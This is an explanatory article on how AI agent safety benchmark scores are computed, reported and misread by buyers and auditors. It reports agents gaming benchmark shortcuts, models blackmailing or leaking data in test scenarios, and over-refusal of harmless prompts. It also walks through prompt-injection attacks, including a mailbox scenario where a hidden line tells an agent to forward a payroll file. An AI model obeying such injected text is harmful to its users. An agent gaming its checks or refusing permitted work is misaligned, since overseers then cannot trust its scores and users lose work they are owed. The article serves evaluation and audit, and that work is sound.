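# Reporting AI agent safety benchmark results to buyers and auditors

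## What is an agent safety benchmark, and who relies on its results?

An agent safety benchmark is a fixed set of test scenarios and a scoring rule that together measure how often an AI agent behaves unsafely. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, running code, and paying invoices. Companies and governments choose which agents to buy partly based on their benchmark scores, and auditors have to decide how much to rely on those scores.

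In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) counted two agent safety benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Safety tests for chatbots are older, but agents can do more damage. As Li and colleagues point out, a filter can catch a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but no filter can catch an email that an agent has already sent or a transfer it has already made. An agent also works in many steps, and each step can add to the harm of the one before.

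### The vocabulary

A scenario is one test situation, such as a mailbox with a particular user request and a particular trap in it. An attempt is one try by an attacker, or one run of the agent, within that scenario. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, calls these "test items" and "trials". Scenarios and attempts need separate names because language models are partly random, so an agent may avoid a trap on one attempt and fall into the same trap on the next.

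The pass rate is the share of scenarios, or of attempts, in which the agent behaved safely, and anyone quoting it should specify which. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted, so lower is safer. ASR at k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. These metrics can give very different impressions of the same system. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts, and a seller could truthfully quote either figure.

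One of the two kinds of attack that recur in these tests is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread mail. One message looks like a routine note from a supplier but contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest payroll file to an outside address. The employee may never see that line. If the agent sends the file, the attack has succeeded. Agents are vulnerable to this because the model usually receives its developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST.

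To turn this story into a scenario, a benchmark author fills a simulated mailbox, adds the hostile message, gives the agent a simulated tool for sending mail and lets the agent run. A program can then check the outbox for any mail the agent sent.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt meant to make a model do what its developer forbids. For example, a clerk might talk the company's own agent into forging a receipt. A prompt injection comes from someone else, such as a stranger who hides instructions for the agent in an invoice. Either attack may be static, meaning the attacker writes it beforehand and does not change it, or adaptive, meaning the attacker revises it in response to the defence and to earlier results.

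A judge then decides whether each run counts as safe. The judge may be a rule, a program, another language model or a person. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 28 use a fixed rule or a check on the state of the test environment, seven use a language model, and five use hand-written marking schemes or a mixture of methods.

Safeguards are the protections around the model, such as classifiers that screen incoming text, limits on what the agent may do, or a human who approves payments. Together with the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and settings, they make up the configuration, which is the exact system tested. A score applies to a configuration, and seemingly minor details can change it. On the benchmark AgentDojo, one dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4o has an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.69% on the original leaderboard. The same release has an ASR of 31.4%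 in a second implementation, which Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents in a public collection of test code hosted by the UK government. The second implementation uses different software to handle the agent's tool calls, among other changes.

### What four well-known benchmarks test

AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and R-Judge, all published in 2024, each produce a result that could loosely be called a safety score, but they test rather different things.

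*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four simulated settings, including an online bank and an office suite with email, and combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to create 629 security cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. A program then checks the state of the simulated bank. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because a prompt injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

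*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also tests for prompt injection. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions are for direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and the other 32 are for stealing private data. Each test starts with the text containing the hidden instruction already in the agent's input, and the attack counts as successful if the agent carries out that instruction.

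*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond when the user openly asks for something harmful. It contains 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment, and supplies imitation tools for carrying them out. The main score reflects how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly is rated less harmful than one that finishes it.

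*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge the safety of other agents' behaviour, without asking them to act themselves. Trained annotators labelled 569 stored records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, and the benchmark tests whether models reach the same verdicts. A high score is evidence that a model can recognise danger in another agent's log, which is useful for a monitor but is a different skill from using tools safely. Li and colleagues therefore list R-Judge as a related resource rather than among their 40 behavioural benchmarks.

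### From the benchmark's author to the auditor

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with a developer who compares candidate models for an agent on one safety score, but others use benchmark results too. The benchmark's author publishes the scenarios and the scoring rule. The model developer trains a model, runs the scenarios on it, and publishes the results in a system card, the document that reports its tests of the model at release. A vendor, sometimes the same company, sells an agent built on that model. A buyer purchases the agent, and an auditor independently examines the claims about it.

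NIST expects buyers to read benchmark results. Its invitation to comment on draft guidance for benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also presents comparisons of models' security as useful to anyone choosing a model for an agent, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

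Buyers and auditors usually receive less detail than the tester had. The detail most easily lost is the denominator, the number of cases behind a percentage, and sometimes it is unclear from the start. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, 26 of 45 entries lack a count of tasks or of tools. Zhan and colleagues define two attack success rates for InjecAgent, one over all of an agent's outputs and one over only the valid outputs, which excludes garbled or empty replies. When Wang and colleagues ran 300 of the InjecAgent cases on 22 models, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. For the model with the lowest share, the success rate over valid outputs is based on about 116 cases.

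Developers then condense the result to fit a table. The table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists an AgentDojo attack success rate of 0.33 and an AgentHarm "violation rate" of 0.30, without the number of cases or a description of the attack for either. In the AgentHarm paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues measure both how often an agent refuses and how much of the harmful work it completes, and the table doesn't show which of these the 0.30 reflects.

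Details of the tested configuration are often lost when benchmark results pass from developer to vendor. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic measured prompt injection against its model Opus 4.8 in four settings, including a coding environment, and that the rates differed by an order of magnitude between settings. A vendor that builds an invoicing product on such a model creates a fifth setting, with its own prompt, tools and permissions. None of the four rates describes that setting, although any of them could appear in the vendor's sales material.

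Buyers often hear a failure rate without hearing what kind of attack it covers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat, but that attacks hidden in content the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. A brochure with only the lower figure would be accurate but of little help to a company whose agent reads documents from outside sources. News headlines can leave out even more. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. The "may" in the headline fairly signals uncertainty, but a buyer would need the number of scenarios, which people repeat less often than the headline.

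An auditor who works from the buyer's files may find only the percentage, with no supporting records. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep their logs, the model version, the version of the test code and all relevant settings, because otherwise nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the results later. If the tester did not keep these records, or the vendor did not pass them on, the auditor can examine little beyond the wording of the claim.

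Evaluation, audit and certification are different activities. In an evaluation, someone gives the agent a set of tasks and scores what it does. An audit is an independent examination of whether the evidence, including test results, supports a company's claims. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. A vendor with an excellent benchmark score has an evaluation, but may have neither an audit nor a certification.

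### An invoice agent that is "98% safe"

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells an invoice-processing agent. The agent opens invoices that suppliers email in, checks them against purchase orders, enters them in the accounts and schedules the payments. The vendor claims on its website and in its reply to a buyer's security questionnaire that the agent is "98% safe". It bases this claim on 500 test runs, of which the agent passed 490.

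The arithmetic is right, and everyone involved may be honest. But the buyer's finance director has to decide whether to give this agent access to the company's bank account, and the auditor has to decide whether the claim is supported. Both need to ask some questions first.

- Did the vendor run 500 different scenarios once each, or 50 scenarios ten times each?
- What did the agent have to do to pass? Would it have passed by doing nothing, or by failing to open the invoice?
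- Who or what was the judge, and did anyone check its verdicts?
- What happened in the ten failures? An invoice filed under the wrong month and a payment to a criminal's account would each count as one.
- How far might the figure move if the vendor ran another 500 tests of the same kind?
- Did anybody attack the agent in these runs? If so, was the attacker an outsider with a doctored invoice or an employee with a jailbreak, and could the attacker learn from a failure and try again?
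- Which dangers did the scenarios leave out? Did any of them test, say, whether the agent would reveal one supplier's prices to another?
- Is the configuration that the vendor tested the one on sale, with the same model version, the same payment permissions and the same human approval step, and has any of it changed since?
- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and did the vendor have other results that it chose not to print?

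## What exactly does a pass rate count?

The invoice vendor's 98% means that 490 of 500 runs passed. A buyer needs to know what the vendor counted in each number, who decided that a run had passed, and how the vendor combined different kinds of runs. Some of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points without any change to the agent.

### Attempts and scenarios

Suppose the vendor ran 50 scenarios ten times each. The pass rate per attempt is 98% whether the ten failures all came from one scenario or each came from a different one. If a scenario passes only when all ten of its runs were safe, the pass rate per scenario is 98% in the first case and 80% in the second.

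| Where the ten failures fell | Pass rate per attempt | Pass rate per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All in one scenario | 490 of 500 (98%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Two in each of five scenarios | 490 of 500 (98%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| One in each of ten scenarios | 490 of 500 (98%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

In the top row, the agent failed one scenario ten times out of ten, so an attacker could exploit that weakness at will. In the bottom row, ten different traps each worked once in ten tries. If each trap's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who sends the same doctored invoice ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

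Anthropic published both a per-attempt and a per-scenario rate for its model Opus 4.8 working in a browser. VentureBeat explains that the test used ten attacks in each of 129 web environments. The per-attempt rate is the share of all those attacks that got through, and the per-scenario rate is the share of environments where at least one did. For the later Opus 5, Schneier gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

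A buyer can't calculate one of these rates from the other. If every attack on GPT 5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. This is probably because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others, so the successful attacks are concentrated in them.

Other denominators are possible. In a chart of browser attacks on four Claude models, Anthropic computes the ASR as a share of the attacks each model encountered, which presumably leaves out any attack on a page the agent never opened. This is a sensible way to measure a model's resistance, but it gives a higher ASR than dividing by every attack the testers planted.

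### What counts as a failure

Benchmarks also differ in how far an agent has to go before its behavior counts as a failure. InjecAgent (Zhan et al.) counts a data-stealing attack as successful only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. Among valid outputs, an agent built on Claude 2 fetched the data 26.5% of the time but completed both steps only 14.8% of the time, so counting fetches alone would have nearly doubled its failure rate. For an agent built on GPT-4, the two rates were nearly the same (32.7% and 31.9%) because it almost always sent the data it had fetched.

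Benchmarks also differ in how they count an agent that tries to do harm and fails. AgentHarm counts it as safe, as Wang and colleagues point out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter rules that a group of government evaluators chose for a joint test of two agents in nine languages. If the user asks for something malicious, the agent passes only if it refuses outright. If the request is harmless but the agent meets a prompt injection, it fails if it follows any part of the injection or refuses the user's request. If the request is ambiguous, an agent that can't get its tools to work also fails.

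This last rule counts both incompetent and dangerous behavior as failure. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some execution failure, so the exercise's low pass rates (roughly 14% to 57%, depending on the model and language) partly reflect incompetence. Seah and colleagues conclude that a single overall pass rate is hard to interpret and that separate rates for each type of task are more meaningful.

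Jailbreak tests have the same problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they sometimes could not reproduce published attack success rates. One reason they give is that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose.

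Averaging can hide the result that matters most. Suppose 40 of the vendor's 50 scenarios contain ordinary invoices, ten contain doctored ones, and all ten failed runs involve doctored invoices. The agent passed 400 of 400 ordinary runs and 90 of 100 doctored ones. Pooling the runs gives 98%, and averaging the two categories gives 95%. The pass rate on doctored invoices, which the finance director probably cares about most, is 90%.

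*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) objects to averages over repeated runs for a similar reason. A mean hides how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs, so the paper recommends that testers also report the worst case, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures.

### How always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690

A summary formula can mislead even when all the counts behind it are right. On R-Judge, where models label other agents' records as safe or unsafe, Yuan and colleagues rank the models by F1 score. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe", with precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct:

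F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a policy that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If π is the share of unsafe records in the set, then a share π of its labels are correct, so its precision is π. Substituting these values gives:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Wang and colleagues counted 301 unsafe records among the 571 in the current release of R-Judge, so π is 0.527 and the policy of always answering "unsafe" scores 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five showed some ability to tell safe from unsafe records. The original R-Judge paper compares its models with random guessing, which scores 0.513, but not with a constant answer. Of the 11 models in that paper, only GPT-4o, at 0.745, scores above 0.690.

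F1 does not directly count safe records correctly identified as safe. It also depends on the mix of records. If 90% of them were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.947.

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. It is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels "safe". Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, and always answering "safe" gives 0 and 1, so both average 0.5. More generally, a policy that answers "unsafe" with probability q, regardless of the record, has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any value of π.

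Two of the models in Wang and colleagues' test have nearly the same F1 score but differ widely in how often they recognise safe records. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of them and has an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4%, and its published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies are further apart, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. If a company used the Llama model to monitor its invoice agent, the monitor would flag nearly every payment.

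### Replies that nobody can score

Some runs end in a reply that is neither safe nor unsafe. Zhan and colleagues exclude these invalid outputs from InjecAgent's main success rate because they show only that the model didn't follow its instructions.

Leaving out invalid outputs is reasonable when there are few of them, but in the rerun by Wang and colleagues, more than half of one model's outputs were invalid. The researchers therefore calculated two bounds for each model: a lower bound that counts every invalid output as a successful attack, and an upper bound that counts every invalid output as safe. If s of v valid outputs are safe, out of n cases in total, the usual score is s/v, the lower bound is s/n and the upper bound is (s + n − v)/n. For Llama-3.1-8B, s is 37, v is 116 and n is 300.

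| Model | Valid outputs | Safe, among valid outputs | Safe, if invalid = attack | Safe, if invalid = safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 of 300 | 59.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

The distance between the bounds is the share of invalid outputs, which is 61 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for o3-mini. The Llama model comes out slightly ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash if invalid outputs count as safe, but 39 points behind if only valid outputs are counted. Less capable models tended to produce more invalid outputs, so the gaps are not random.

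The product determines which bound is closer to the truth. If the invoice agent stops after a garbled reply and calls a colleague, the run does no harm. If it retries automatically, the attacker gets another attempt.

### How often is the judge wrong?

Maple and colleagues tested chat models, not agents, and checked their judge, a group of language models, against human labels. The judge passed 16.4% of the responses that broke the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. They had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to cause more false alarms. They warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise.

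A buyer can't simply use these error rates to correct the published results, because the judge's error rate depends heavily on which responses it grades. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all acceptable responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any system. The benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of acceptable responses across the whole benchmark than in the sample with human labels.

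The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 of the 859 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a reliability scale), but one person labelled the rest.

When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms matters. The vendor's 98% pass rate means the judge flagged ten of the invoice agent's 500 runs as failures. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe runs would report about that many even if the agent never failed, and a judge that misses half of all failures would also report ten if there had really been twenty.

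Agents seem to be harder to judge than chatbots. In the international exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two model judges with human annotators. One judge's verdicts differed from the humans' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, which would inflate a pass rate, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one case, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the task as harmless. In others, an agent started a malicious task, then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete.

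The human annotators also disagreed with one another and had to discuss, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. If the test's designers haven't settled such a question, neither a human nor an automated judge can answer it accurately.

Model judges do better on narrower questions. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a model judge decided whether attacks on language tasks had succeeded, and it agreed with the majority of three experts on 91% to 93% of records. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.85.

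A pass rate may also be skewed when a model judges its own outputs. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also tests it. It therefore checks for self-preference with judges from other model families, includes a blinded study with human annotators, and calculates a second attack success rate (ASR) without a model judge. A buyer who sees only the first ASR would want to know whether these checks supported it.

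### Faults in the test itself

A benchmark can also have faults that no judge would catch. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

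Some of the errors were large. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Faults can also lower scores. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser problems, which made one agent's score on that part 28 points too low.

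*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for similar faults. Its method, HackDetect, uses a language model to check whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score then overstated the agent's ability. The share of runs with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67.0% across benchmarks. It was highest on Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the paper that contained the answer and copied from it.

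These shares don't measure how common the problem is across benchmarks, because for five of the benchmarks the researchers had picked out suspicious runs beforehand. The method also missed nine of 38 known cases in a sample that people had labelled. The evidence on severity is clearer. In five cases the researchers could compare scores with and without the shortcut, and these differed by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from an empty submission that received full marks.

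Nearly all of this evidence comes from capability tests. But safety benchmarks are built from the same parts, including simulated tools, checks on the final state and model judges, so there is little reason to expect them to be free of such faults. In the mailbox scenario, a hidden line tells the agent to forward the payroll file. If the program checks only the outbox, an agent that shares the file through a public link will pass. The checklist covers this kind of error by requiring the expected end states to include every way to achieve the goal.

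An agent can also pass a safety test because the attack was badly made. When Zhan and colleagues generated attacker instructions for InjecAgent with GPT-4, about 30% lacked details the agent would have needed to carry them out. They corrected these by hand, since otherwise agents would have passed without resisting anything. In the international exercise, Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied an injection as ordinary text instead of treating it as an instruction, which they took as a sign that the injections needed to be more realistic.

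### An agent that does nothing

The easiest way for an agent to avoid harmful actions is to do nothing. On the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. Those tasks were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the benchmark counted an untouched database as success. The empty agent did better than one built on GPT-4o. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". They add that developers can raise a system's resistance score by training it to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. They advise reading safety scores together with capability scores.

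Real models can show milder forms of the same problem. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.81. On a separate test, it refused 60% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, twice as many as any other model. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with so many invalid outputs on InjecAgent, had the highest AgentHarm score, 0.89. Because a failed attempt at harm counts as safe, the score alone doesn't show how often this model refused and how often it was unable to do the task.

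Across 17 models, Wang and colleagues found practically no correlation between AgentHarm safety and the refusal of harmless prompts, so this concern doesn't justify dismissing all high safety scores. But a buyer is choosing one model, and can easily check whether the concern applies to it if the tester recorded task success in the same runs.

Some benchmarks also measure whether the agent completes legitimate tasks. AgentDojo scores both security and the completion of the user's task, and the international exercise fails an agent that refuses a harmless request. But Abdelnabi and colleagues found no benchmark that measures both whether agents doing security work are effective and whether they are safe to deploy.

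For the invoice agent, the useful figure is the share of runs that were both safe and successful. Suppose that in the 490 safe runs the agent processed 300 invoices correctly and stalled on the other 190. The vendor can truthfully claim a 98% pass rate, but only 60% of the runs were both safe and successful. A rival agent that was safe in 480 runs and finished the job in 470 of them would be far more useful, despite its lower pass rate of 96%. Whether it is the better purchase depends on what happened in its 20 unsafe runs.

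## Can one benchmark score stand for an agent's safety?

For a buyer comparing two invoice agents, picking the one with the higher safety score makes sense only if the score reflects the kinds of safety the buyer needs. It may not, even if the results were counted carefully.

Measurement specialists treat this as a question of validity. Wang and colleagues explain that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. A written test of road signs is a good way to find out whether people know the signs, but it shouldn't be used to choose a bus driver. Similarly, InjecAgent may be a sound way to compare how often models follow instructions hidden in a tool's output, but still be a poor way to choose the safest agent.

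Some companies encourage buyers to rank models by a single number. Microsoft says in the documentation for its model leaderboards that it uses HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, "to proxy model safety", and in its announcement it tells customers they can identify the safest model by its attack success rate. Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* averages three metrics (prompt resistance, data protection and factual accuracy) into a "Safety Score" out of 100. Three models in its ranking score 81. A model could get that score with 81 on every metric, or with two perfect scores and a 43. A company whose agent reads invoices from strangers would want to know which metric had the low score.

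### Eighteen models in three different orders

Wang and colleagues tested whether one safety score can replace another when a developer ranks models. They ran up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Eighteen models have scores on all of the first three benchmarks, but only five have AgentDojo scores. The table shows four of the 18, with each model's rank in brackets. Higher scores are safer. The R-Judge column gives specificity because a model that always answers "unsafe" can score well on F1, the benchmark's usual metric.

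| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 (15th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.80 (5th) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.94 (2nd) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise first place on AgentHarm for a product built on Llama-3.1-8B, or first place on InjecAgent for one built on GPT-4.1-nano. Some models, such as Nova-Lite, do well on all three benchmarks.

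The differences are too large to come from the choice of test cases. When the researchers resampled the cases within each benchmark, the order of the models barely changed. Invalid outputs don't explain the differences either. Llama-3.1-8B would still rank only 13th if every invalid InjecAgent output counted as safe. But the researchers ran each model once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs.

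In an earlier comparison of seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising safe records on R-Judge, suggesting that caution about harmful tasks came with too many false alarms. The rank correlation, ρ, was -0.64, on a scale where +1 means the same order, -1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship. With 18 models it was +0.02, but that figure is uncertain too, since leaving out one developer's models can move it anywhere from -0.22 to +0.39.

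When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated scores would produce correlations this strong about as often. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and a general knowledge test also weakened as more models were added, from 0.85 for the first nine to 0.16 for 20.

Comparison tables in sales material often cover seven products or fewer, and the seller chooses both the rivals and the benchmark. Such a table can show how those products scored, but it can't support a general claim such as "safer agents are less useful". A buyer should ask which rivals and which other test results the seller left out.

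### How much do four benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues compared 12 newer models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench has no attacker and tests whether an agent will break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. They used a statistic called Kendall's W to summarise how closely the four rankings agreed.

To calculate W for n models and m benchmarks, rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then, ignoring ties:

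W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

If every benchmark puts the models in the same order, the rank totals are as spread out as possible and W is 1. If good ranks on one benchmark cancel bad ranks on another, all the totals are equal and W is 0. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m for m benchmarks, or 0.25 for four.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. They found no evidence of agreement, but their check was too small to rule it out. Only 11 models had complete data, and ten of them tied at zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings contains almost no information. On AgentHarm, five of the 11 scored 0.04 or 0.06, on only 50 tasks each.

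The AgentDojo results also look doubtful. They show attacks succeeding 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% against Grok 4.20. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which uses different tasks and attacks, hidden instructions succeeded about 10% to 13% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 58% to 59% against GPT-5.4.

One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo column is reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But the documentation in the public test code for AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes "security" both as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the ASR, which are opposites. Li and colleagues defend the 100% figures by noting that models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if the column were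 reversed. Llama 4 Maverick's results are some evidence against a reversal. It was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection, and a reversal would cut its AgentDojo ASR from 92% to 8%.

W depends heavily on the direction of this column. Calculated from the rounded scores in the published table with the standard correction for ties, W is about 0.19 with the column as printed and 0.56 with it reversed. A W of 0.56 would be moderate agreement, with a p-value of about 0.01, and Grok 4.20 would rank last of the 11 on every benchmark. Until someone confirms the column's direction, W = 0.10 is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

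Some benchmarks other than AgentDojo also rank models differently from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safest models on AgentHarm, but broke the rules in 45% of its ODCV-Bench runs, the second-highest rate. On InjecAgent, 42% of attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick and no more than 2% against any other model, yet Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench (16%).

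How models compare can also change within one benchmark when the attacker's goal changes. *On Task, Off Track* reports that AgentDojo attacks with fixed goals succeeded on the first attempt 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task, the rates were 13.7% and 3.4%. With an invoice agent, the first kind of attack might get a stranger paid, while the second might get the right supplier paid the wrong amount. A buyer who saw only the first pair of figures would think the two models about equally safe.

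### Safety or general ability?

A safety score may largely reflect how capable a model is. In 2024, *Safetywashing* compared dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The paper also warns that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

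Greater ability can raise or lower an agent's safety score. Spotting a suspicious payment in a log takes comprehension, so stronger models tend to do better at it. But following an attacker's instructions also takes ability, and a weak agent may fail to notice them. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded less often against an agent using the open model OSS-120B (30.9%) than against agents using GPT models, because OSS-120B's limited context made it miss some of the injected text. A buyer who upgrades to a more capable model may lose that kind of protection.

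Wang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Whether R-Judge scores tracked ability depended on the scoring formula. Balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at +0.71 and with GPQA at +0.49. Specificity, which counts only the safe records, correlated with them at +0.16 and +0.07.

They then combined the two exams into one ability score and compared it with three other kinds of behaviour:

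| Behaviour | Correlation with ability | Correlation with more models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | -0.44 (21 models) | -0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More able models completed more tasks but weren't consistently safer. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar exam results, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives a similar example from a public attack competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the hardest GPQA questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

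Both exams measure knowledge and reasoning, not tool use, so they may miss the abilities that matter most in an agent. Still, given these results, a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest, or that a higher safety score reflects anything more than capability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a much larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. These benchmarks test single replies, not agents. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to score worse on them.

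One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. It asks questions such as which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

### Several scores instead of one

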